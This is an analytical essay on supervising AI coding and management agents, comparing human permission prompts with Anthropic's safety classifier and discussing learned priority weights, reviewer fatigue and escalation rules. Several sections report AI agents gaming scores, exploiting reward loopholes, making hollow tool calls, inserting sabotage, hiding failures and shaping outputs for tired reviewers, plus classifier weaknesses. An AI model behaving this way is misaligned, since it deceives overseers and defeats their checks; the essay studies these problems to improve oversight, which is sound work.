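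Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission prompt, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

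| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester checking the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

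The testers also did worse as sessions went on. Early in a session, they blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 per cent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency of reviewers to approve without scrutiny after many requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

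The testers had little reason to protect a test environment, so developers guarding their own company's database would probably do better. But even if the testers had blocked six times as many commands, they would still have blocked fewer than the classifier.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

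The commands in the test were dangerous whatever the employer's priorities, and the classifier worked from written rules and had not learned from any employer's feedback. The result is good evidence that software can enforce hard constraints better than a person clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence about a learned priority mapping. An agent can leave the library patch until Friday without issuing a dangerous command, so this classifier could allow every step it took.

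### Commands approved, plans rejected

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the requests were safe. Anthropic thinks most of them probably are. People's settings are better evidence of impatience, because 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

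The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. This is the most encouraging number for human monitoring on Anthropic's page, and it fits the argument by Baum and colleagues that supervision should concentrate on planning. A reviewer can judge from a plan whether this is the work she wants, which is harder when a permission prompt shows her one command whose purpose she may have forgotten. Still, we can't tell from the rejection rate whether people rejected the right plans.

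### What the classifier misses

A classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter as much as its catches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports both for an earlier version of the auto mode classifier. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews those flags.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
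|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure matters most because it comes from real behaviour, but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

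When dangerous actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can make most blocks false alarms. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about forty safe ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If every block went to the lead engineer, she would soon learn to dismiss them. Anthropic's system instead returns each block to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed, and escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

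People don't always act on a warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with an explicit warning from a monitor, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

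Supporters of human monitoring could have predicted this weakness, because the person who made the request knows what she meant by it. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its August announcement still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Consent is even harder to establish in a team of agents. A subordinate agent gets its instructions from the coordinating layer, and a classifier that monitors only the subordinate may misclassify them as the user's. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when one agent delegates work to another and again when the results come back. At the software firm, a check on delegation might have flagged the request to delete old storage volumes before it led to the deletion of customer backups.

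### When more escalation catches less

If people tire, sending them more decisions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works through this with a simple model of a reviewer:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The human reviewer catches every mistake until she reaches her capacity. Each review after that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. If her capacity is 25 reviews, her reliability falls to 50 per cent by the 50th. At two minutes a review, she would reach her capacity in 50 minutes.

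Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents that were chosen to be difficult, 83 of which counted as dangerous. A language model scored the risk of each action, with fixed rules for the clear cases. Software then sent every action that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run. The best threshold was an intermediate one, because a high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review and a low one sends them to a tired reviewer who approves them.

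| Reviewer capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan left fatigue out of the calculation and weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, escalating almost everything came out as the best policy. A safety team that also left out fatigue could therefore choose a harmful policy.

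All of this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. No real person reviewed anything, and one author labelled all 125 actions. Anthropic's testers offer a rough check on the curve. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked at about three-tenths of their early rate, while Turan's reviewer falls to half its starting rate at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th. The assumed decline is therefore not unreasonable, but the starting point looks unrealistic compared with these testers, who caught 17 per cent, because Turan's reviewer catches everything at first.

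### When reviewers disagree about what is a mistake

Counting mistakes is easy only when everyone agrees on what they are. To measure agreement, Turan had three AI personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance, label the same 125 actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. This statistic compares how often several reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

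kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed about 71 per cent of the time.

The cautious and compliance personas mostly agreed (0.71, on a similar measure for pairs). The pragmatic persona agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47), and labelled 87 actions safe, compared with the cautious persona's 45. Turan built these differences in appetite for risk into the personas, so their level of agreement doesn't show how much real colleagues would disagree.

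Real users can want different things from the same task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that three participants in the aquarium task noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day. One wanted the average price, one the highest, and one only weekend prices. Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what the agent had found. An agent can't be checked in advance against a standard its user hasn't settled on, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that review by users is likely to remain necessary even as models improve.

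Human monitoring is less reliable when reviewers disagree about priorities, because the result of a review depends on who is on duty. After the breach, the firm's lead engineer wants the order B, A, C and its head of finance wants C, B, A. They agree on only one of the three pairs, so the Kendall correlation between their rankings is −1/3. An agent that follows the engineer's order perfectly will look badly misaligned when the head of finance reads the dashboard.

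A learned priority mapping has the same problem. It can't perfectly match the choices of two people who contradict each other, and if the firm fits it to the engineer's choices alone, it will flag agents for doing what the head of finance asked. When people do the monitoring, the conflict tends to become visible when one manager reverses another's decision, whereas averaged weights can hide it. If each manager has a separate model, software can list the pairs of tasks on which the models differ, but the managers still have to resolve the conflict.

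Detection rates also mean less when people disagree about what is a mistake. A figure such as 89 per cent makes sense for commands that almost anyone would call dangerous. But if two competent managers would order a queue differently, it may be impossible to count an agent's mistakes until the organisation decides whose order to follow.

### Whether the job wears people down

A break may cure ordinary tiredness, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also worry about a slower decline, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to agents get less practice at it, so they get worse at noticing mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which machines take over the routine work that had trained people for the rare emergencies they still have to handle. An engineer who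 hasn't patched a library herself for a year may no longer know at a glance which patches will take the product offline.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiments of its own. They cite studies linking long-term AI use to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, but some of this evidence is self-reported or comes from tasks such as essay writing. The argument is plausible for people who oversee agents, though nobody has yet measured how fast their abilities decline.

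One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a plan with many steps as it runs. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports both views. Experience with agents didn't help people find silent defects, which suggests that people learn little from use alone. But participants saw how their solutions had done after the first round of tasks. The share of defects they resolved then rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent in the second round, so people may well adapt if somebody shows them what they missed.

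Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but they point out that an explanation is only useful to someone who still has the skill to question it, and that no interface makes up for a shift that is too long. They propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation |
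| Decision design | The agent finishes a whole unit of work and presents it for review together |
| Monitoring of reviews | The organisation plants known errors and sees whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and gain nothing by approving |

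Some of these work well for checking how an agent orders its tasks. The lead engineer could write down her own order for the queue before she sees the agent's, so that it doesn't influence hers. If she reviewed a day's tasks together, she would also see what the agent had put off.

Rotation works very well in Turan's model. Five people with a capacity of 25 each could review all 125 actions and never get tired enough to miss one. Anthropic's test suggests that rotation would help less in practice, because people may not look closely even when they are rested. Testers early in their sessions still let five out of six dangerous commands through.

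Planted errors may help more, since they give people a reason to look. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people pay closer attention only very briefly after a failure. If so, an organisation would have to plant errors often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know how they are being measured may start working to improve their scores.

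Most of the remedies take up people's time, which was already scarce. If having to record her own view first lengthens a reviewer's checks from 3 minutes to 5, she can supervise 7 agents that each work for 30 minutes between checks, down from 11.

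## Whether learned priorities stay right when they change or are optimised

A firm that is short of reviewers will want software to take over more of the checking, and later perhaps some of the decisions. Agents then optimise for the firm's learned priority mapping, either by using it to choose tasks or by training on it, so a mistake that would once have raised a false flag now determines which work they do. The mapping may be out of date or be based on careless feedback, and agents may find ways to score well without doing what the firm wants. There may also be no single set of priorities to learn.

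### Old weights after the breach

Suppose that, on the afternoon of the breach, the maintenance agent has time for only one more task. The software still uses the ordinary weights, so it gives the slot to task A, the login fault. Under the firm's new weights, A is worth 0.30 and task B, the library patch, is worth 0.65. The firm therefore loses

0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35

which is more than half of what the slot could have been worth. The software raises no flag, because A really does come first under the weights it has. The firm pays a similar price every time a retention job takes a slot from a security job, until the weights change.

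How quickly new feedback changes the weights depends on how the software treats old feedback. Suppose the firm recorded 60 comparisons between jobs like A and jobs like B before the breach, and managers put the retention job first every time. If every answer counts equally, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that each kind of job comes first to the share of comparisons in which managers put it first, so they would have to put the security job first 61 times before the model changed its order.

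The software could discount old answers instead. If each answer counts for 10 per cent less than the one after it, seven new answers outweigh all the earlier ones. But the model then never works from more than the equivalent of ten answers, so a few odd decisions could overturn an order of priorities that the firm settled long ago. The order should change immediately after a breach but not after an afternoon of careless answers, and the answers alone don't always show which has happened.

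But a manager who knows about the breach can enter new weights herself instead of waiting for the software to relearn them. This is easy if the software takes the weights as an input, but much harder if the firm trained the agent with the mapping as its reward, because the old weights have shaped the agent's behaviour and the firm must retrain it.

The coordinator that Su and colleagues trained avoids this problem by reading the user's preferences with each request. Training raised its preference score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.3 to 46.7, while Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the other models, scored 40.2. However, each preference came with a new question, whereas a breach happens mid-job, when some work is half finished and other agents are waiting for it.

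### Managers whose priorities shift halfway

Masters and colleagues model this harder case by treating a workflow as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several decision-makers act on incomplete views of a situation that changes partly by chance. The situation includes the task graph, the workers, their messages, the documents they have produced, and the priority weights of the stakeholder (the person the work is for). Those weights can change at any step, and the manager agent may not be able to see them. If it cannot, it has to ask the stakeholder or infer the change from what the stakeholder does.

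Existing methods address only part of this problem. Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles several objectives but, according to Masters and colleagues, assumes they are fixed in advance and fails when their weights change during the work. Learning from human preferences usually produces a single score, which hides the trade-offs between objectives. Some newer methods can track a score that drifts over time, but still use only one.

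The GPT-5 managers described earlier worked in a simulator that Masters and colleagues built to study this problem. Its 20 workflows include responding to a data breach and launching an airline route. In its standard pattern, the stakeholder cares most about speed at first, then quality, then compliance. These changes come about one third and two thirds of the way through the 100 actions the manager may take.

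Masters and colleagues tested three managers. One reasoned before each action, one assigned every task at the start, and one had to take actions of a randomly chosen type. They ran each manager on every workflow with five random seeds. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random type of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |
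| Reasoning at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start could not respond to any change of priorities, yet it scored highest on goal completion. This measure awards points for 10 to 25 deliverables based on how critical each is to the business, regardless of what the stakeholder currently cares about most, so a manager could ignore every change and still score well. The manager that reasoned at each step was also slow, averaging 46.9 simulated hours, partly because some tasks had to wait for work done by simulated people.

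A separate measure, preference alignment, addresses the question more directly. It multiplies the score for each objective by the stakeholder's weight and adds the results, as the software firm does with its tasks. Masters and colleagues describe the results as low to moderate across the workflows. GPT-5 did little better than the older GPT-4.1 on this measure, although it finished more of the work and split tasks into smaller ones 14.5 times as often. It also sent fewer than half as many messages. That count combines messages to the stakeholder with messages to workers, but sending fewer seems unwise when the stakeholder may have changed her mind.

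A low alignment score doesn't prove that a manager missed a change, since poor work on every objective would also lower the score. The experiment used a model from August 2025, so its figures are a baseline for later models, not a measure of what they can do. The results are evidence that prompting a capable model to manage isn't enough to make it reliably follow shifting priorities. They show little about how well a learned mapping would adapt, because nobody had trained these managers on a stakeholder's feedback.

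*AgentOrch* (2026) also compares planning everything beforehand with deciding step by step, using 650 business procedures and 3,220 variants of them. The variants change the inputs and the conditions under which the work runs, but not the task description. The benchmark therefore tests whether a plan still works when circumstances change, but not when priorities do.

Masters and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would make changes easier to absorb. The manager agent would hold all the weights and adjust them after talking to the stakeholder, while each subordinate agent pursued a single objective, so a change would have to reach only the manager. But the subordinate agents would have very narrow jobs, and the teams studied by Shen and colleagues lost sight of constraints when jobs were narrow.

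### When a measure parts from the aim

Even up-to-date weights can misdirect agents, because they multiply scores, and agents may be able to raise a score without doing anything useful. Economists have also studied this problem in pay. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) analyses contracts that pay an agent for something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fail to give the best possible incentives, even to an agent who doesn't mind risk. How much the principal loses depends on the relationship between the performance measure and her objective.

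Suppose an agent at the software firm has ten hours to spend and is rewarded for customer retention, measured by the number of accounts that remain open. An hour spent fixing faults keeps one customer and is worth $300 to the firm. An hour spent adding steps to the cancellation page keeps open the accounts of two customers who wanted to leave, and loses the firm $100 because their refunds and complaints cost more than the firm earns from them.

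| Hours fixing faults | Hours on the cancellation page | Extra accounts kept | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | $3,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | $1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −$1,000 |

Measured retention doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the work goes from earning the firm $3,000 to costing it $1,000. A manager who saw only the third column would think the work was improving.

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) described performance measures by two properties. Risk is how much a measure moves for reasons outside the agent's control. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that raise true value. Distortion has a simple geometric form. Write the effect of an hour of each activity on the measure as the list (1, 2), and its effect on value, in hundreds of dollars, as (3, −1). If the lists point in the same direction,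 the measure has no distortion. The square of the cosine of the angle between them is

(1 × 3 + 2 × (−1))² / ((1² + 2²) × (3² + 1²)) = 1/50 = 0.02

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the cost of effort on each activity rises with the square of the effort and that the agent doesn't mind risk. Under these assumptions, the result is the share of the attainable value that the firm can get by rewarding the measure. Here the firm can get at most 2 per cent, however carefully it sets the size of the reward.

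A better measure would count only customers who stay without having tried to cancel. If the cancellation page does not affect this measure, the measure's list is (1, 0), and the same formula gives 9/10. The remaining tenth would come from removing obstacles already on the page, which neither measure rewards. The firm gains far more by no longer rewarding a harmful activity than it would by measuring the useful one more precisely.

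Some objectives are hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding an agent for one of several duties draws attention away from the others. Its main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests measured. The paper found that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for other duties that compete with it for the agent's time. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when part of the job can be measured well.

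The software firm can easily measure retention, but security is harder to measure because its benefit is mostly attacks that don't happen. An agent trained on both scores could learn to favour login fixes over security patches, even if the firm weights security more heavily, because the firm sees the benefit of a login fix within days. Software agents don't get tired as teachers do, but the firm's queue still has limited slots.

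A fixed wage has no good equivalent in training, because a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies, whereas most people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable day's work. Two other remedies from Holmstrom and Milgrom carry over better. A principal can restrict the activities that compete with the hard-to-measure duty, so the firm could forbid the agent to edit the cancellation page. The principal can also give the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another. The firm could then reward one agent for closing login faults and have a second agent work only on patches, with people reviewing its work.

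### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

Targets can also shift bad behaviour elsewhere in a real business, even without training. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a single agent named Claudius. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius reported to a manager agent named Seymour Cash.

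Anthropic gave the manager a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on them. In one message, the manager told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and never to set a price with a margin below 50 per cent.

Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items as before. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Anyone who judged the manager by discounts alone would have thought it had solved the problem.

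This looks like the substitution that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, though the cause may have been different. Nobody trained the manager to reduce discounts, and Anthropic suspects that many of the models' mistakes came from their training to be helpful. The manager also worked from stated targets, so the shop did not test learned priorities.

The business started making money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. The same phase also introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item. A third agent, which made branded clothing and other merchandise,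 was more successful than the manager, and Anthropic partly credits the clear separation between its job and Claudius's.

The manager was a poor check partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions to be bought months later, and a staff member had to tell them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

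### Agents that learn to beat the score

Training against a score makes matters worse, because it favours whatever raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent improves its measured performance by exploiting a flaw in the measure. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) gives a strict definition by Skalse and others, under which a proxy is safe from reward hacking only if raising its expected score never lowers the expected true reward. The firm's count of open accounts fails this test at the first step, since moving five hours to the cancellation page raises the count and lowers the value.

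The same work summarises two earlier findings relevant to training agents on learned priorities. Pan and others found that more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards, and that true performance sometimes dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of ability. Gao and others studied reward models fitted to feedback, which are similar to a learned priority mapping, and found that optimising against one beyond a certain point reduced the true reward. A mapping that is accurate enough for current agents may therefore not be accurate enough for more capable ones.

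More recent evidence tentatively supports the same conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a tool-use benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that the further training made exploitation more common in this one family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general trend from comparisons between models, and it recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

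Agents can also follow a required procedure without doing the work it is meant to ensure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a tool because the scoring requires it, then make no real use of the result. It attributes this to scoring that checks only the final state and doesn't constrain the steps in between. A firm that scored only the order in which agents opened their tickets would risk similar behaviour. An agent could open the security patch ticket first, do nothing on it and move on to the login fault.

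Using the mapping only as a monitor reduces this danger without removing it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its output and another judged each version. The judge's scores could keep rising while the true quality fell, even though neither model was being trained. The same could happen with an agent that can see the monitor's score and rewrite its plan until the score improves. The firm could show agents only whether a plan passed, or limit the number of attempts.

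Choosing tasks by score also favours overestimated tasks, even when no agent exploits the scoring. Suppose twenty tasks are each worth exactly 0.40, and the software's estimates of their values have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The task with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.59 on average. With a hundred tasks, it will appear to be worth about 0.65. If agents may propose their own tasks, the list grows, and so does the chance that the top task was chosen because of an error.

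One of several remedies is to train an agent against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does. In the earlier example, the manager had said only that B should come before A, so a wide range of cost weights fitted her answer equally well. B ranks first at cost weights of both one third and 0.1, but C beats A only at one third. An agent trained against both weights would have good reason to start with B, but no reason to treat C as more important than A.

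According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), repeated rounds of human feedback can reduce the over-optimisation of reward models, though each round helps less than the one before. The firm would show managers the queues its trained agents now produce, collect corrections and refit the weights. This is probably the most practical remedy for an organisation because it finds the exploits agents are using, but it needs reviewers who look carefully.

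### Approvals as training data

Tired reviewers tend to approve whatever they see. Under human monitoring, each careless approval lets one mistake through. If the firm also uses approvals as feedback to train the model, the approval teaches the model that the mistake is acceptable, and the model retains this even if the reviewer is careful again the next day.

Suppose an agent proposes doing a retention job before a security job on 100 occasions after the breach. An attentive manager would reverse the order on 80 of them. The reviewer on duty is tired and reverses only a quarter of those, making 20 corrections and 80 approvals. Software that treats an approval as agreement will record the agent's habit as the firm's priority, estimating that managers want the retention job first 80 per cent of the time when they actually want it first only 20 per cent of the time.

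Mitchell and colleagues argue that training could make human reviewers worse at their job. A system rewarded for approvals can learn to produce whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs give reviewers less to question, so they approve even more, and the agent can exploit this to earn reward. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Each link is believable, since they cite evidence that people prefer agreeable systems and that agents sometimes conceal their failures, but nobody knows how strong the loop would be in an ordinary firm.

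Their answer is to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. Planted errors can provide one. If the firm slips some wrong orders into the queue and finds that the reviewer reverses a quarter of them, it can estimate how many wrong orders the agent itself proposed:

20 corrections / 0.25 = 80 wrong orders

She corrected 20 of these, so she missed 60. The method gives the right figures if she never reverses a correct order and the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones. It becomes unreliable when reviewers catch very few errors. At a catch rate of 5 per cent, she would make only four corrections, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by 20.

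Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire. If its plans become smoother and more confident late in the day, the agent may be adapting to people who have stopped reading closely.

A simpler precaution is to leave routine approvals out of the training data and train only on corrections and on comparisons in which a manager ranked the tasks before seeing the agent's order. The firm would have less data, but it would reflect the manager's own judgement. Corrections alone are a biased sample, because they come only from cases where the agent was wrong and somebody noticed, so the comparisons should include some ordinary task queues chosen at random.

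### Two departments and one average

Even if everyone gives careful feedback, it won't produce a single set of priorities when people want different things. In Masters and colleagues' simulator, each workflow has its own preferences. A legal workflow might give governance 35 per cent of the weight and speed 10 per cent, while technology workflows give quality 25 per cent and speed 15 to 20 per cent. In a real firm, the legal and technology departments may send work to the same agents.

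Suppose the software firm learns separate weights for its security and finance departments, and then averages them.

| | Retention weight | Security weight | Cost weight | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security department | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.14 | B, A, C |
| Finance department | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.46 | C, A, B |
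| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | A, B, C |

The security department wants the library patch done first, and the finance department wants the idle servers removed first. Averaging their priorities puts the login fault first, which neither department asked for.

Starting with A is easy to defend as a compromise. By the departments' own values, security loses 0.07 and finance loses 0.12. Finance would lose 0.33 if the firm started with B, and security would lose 0.35 if it started with C. But starting with A is much harder to defend if attackers are already using the hole that the patch would close, because the average doesn't account for whether a job can wait. The firm would need a deadline or a hard constraint to handle urgent jobs.

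If both departments put one task ahead of another, averaging preserves that order. But these departments disagree about every pair of tasks, so this doesn't help here. The Borda count, which the food charity used to combine people's rankings, doesn't help either, because it gives each of the three tasks two points.

The result can also depend on how consistently people answer, which has nothing to do with their priorities. In the Bradley-Terry model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights overall. If this made the finance department's weights three times as large, a plain average would reproduce its exact order of C, A, B. The firm can prevent this by rescaling each department's weights to add up to 1 before combining them.

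Stopping departments from exaggerating is harder. Suppose the security department realises how the average works and claims to care only about security. If finance answers honestly, the patch moves to the top. If finance also exaggerates, claiming to care only about cost, the order becomes C, B, A. This puts the login fault last, although both departments really rank it second and give retention 40 per cent of the weight.

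A department can easily overstate its priorities when asked for numbers. It is less likely to do so if the firm learns the department's weights from its decisions about its own queue, because the department has to live with the results. Even if no department overstates its priorities, the firm must still decide how much each one should count. It could average their weights equally, but after a breach management might well want a different balance.

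## Combining learned priorities with human decisions

Management can decide how much weight to give each department, but it can't rule on each of the 240 tasks that the software firm's agents start every hour. Someone has to choose which of those decisions software may make alone. A growing number of companies and researchers favour a mixed arrangement, in which software makes most decisions and passes the rest to people.

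### Which decisions go to people

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked for views on securing agents that act on real-world systems without waiting for a person. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and cited the AI Approvals feature of its Copilot Studio software as an example.

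Several other companies took a similar view. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise more than 80 responses and report that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all want human approval of consequential actions to depend on the risk. Docusign's example is a $1 million contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Anthropic described letting users review plans and set permissions for each tool, and building models that pause before high-impact actions. These companies sell agents or software that works with them, so they benefit if customers find agents less annoying. But their argument is sound if reviewer capacity is limited.

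Tomašev and colleagues say the level of oversight should depend on a task's criticality (how important it is and how bad failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far its effects can be undone). They would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes work, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand, and sometimes a person would have to approve it first. If a result is too hard to check, the coordinating layer should split the task into smaller ones until each has a test. The proposal is untested, but it is easy to apply to the software firm.

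| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the login fault | Moderate | High, because tests exist | High, because the old version can return | Software |
| Remove idle servers | Low | High | Low once the disks are wiped | A person |
| Email customers about the breach | High | Low, because tone and timing are matters of judgement | None | A person |

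Like single approval requests, these tests don't detect when an agent does tasks in the wrong order. The login fix passes all three tests, and the firm can undo it, but it can't get back the hours the security hole stayed open. The software therefore has to assess each choice together with the task the agent put off.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple escalation rule does this by putting a price on each choice. Ask a person when

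probability of error × cost of the error > cost of the review

After the breach, giving a slot to the login fault instead of the patch lost the firm 0.35 of a point of value. Suppose a point is worth $10,000, so this mistake costs $3,500, and a review costs $40. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has the order wrong, the expected loss is $350 and the review is worth paying for. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a $500 mistake, the expected loss is $5 and the agent should carry on without one.

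Two minutes of an engineer's time costs much less than the $40 price of a review. The rest of the price accounts for the other cases she could have reviewed in that time. If she can review 30 decisions an hour and software sends her 50, each review displaces another, so its cost includes whatever the displaced review would have saved. The firm can raise the price until the number of cases sent to her fits her capacity, and lower it again on a quiet day.

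The rule also assumes that the reviewer will notice the mistake. A reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of mistakes saves $280 of the $350. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. A reviewer who did no better would save about $48, which would barely cover the cost of the review.

Under Microsoft's wording, "higher-impact or uncertain", people would review some cases that they would not review under this rule. If two tasks are so close in value that doing them in the wrong order would lose only $50, a 50 per cent chance of error means an expected loss of $25, which doesn't justify a $40 review. If software escalated every case it was unsure about, the engineer would spend the day reviewing near ties. The decision to review should depend on impact and uncertainty together, so a very large possible loss can justify a review even when an error is unlikely.

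### When the software is confidently wrong

The rule can fail badly if its probability of error comes from the learned model, which is the obvious source. In the earlier example, managers had put retention jobs ahead of security jobs in all 60 comparisons before the breach. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those answers gives the login fault a 100 per cent chance of coming first. The expected loss is then zero, so the rule would not trigger a review, however large the cost of an error. Even with a 1 per cent chance of error, the expected loss would be only $35, while the actual loss is $3,500 because the firm's priorities have changed.

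Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when their facts are wrong. Better calibration would help, but it would not be enough. A model is calibrated if, among the decisions to which it gives a 1 per cent chance of error, about 1 per cent are wrong. The firm's agents start about 480,000 tasks in a year of 250 eight-hour days, so a perfectly calibrated model that gave the decision on each task a 1 per cent chance of error could still make 4,800 mistakes. If those mistakes all came just after sudden changes of priorities, every decision could be wrong for two and a half days a year, while the model still rated each one 99 per cent likely to be right.

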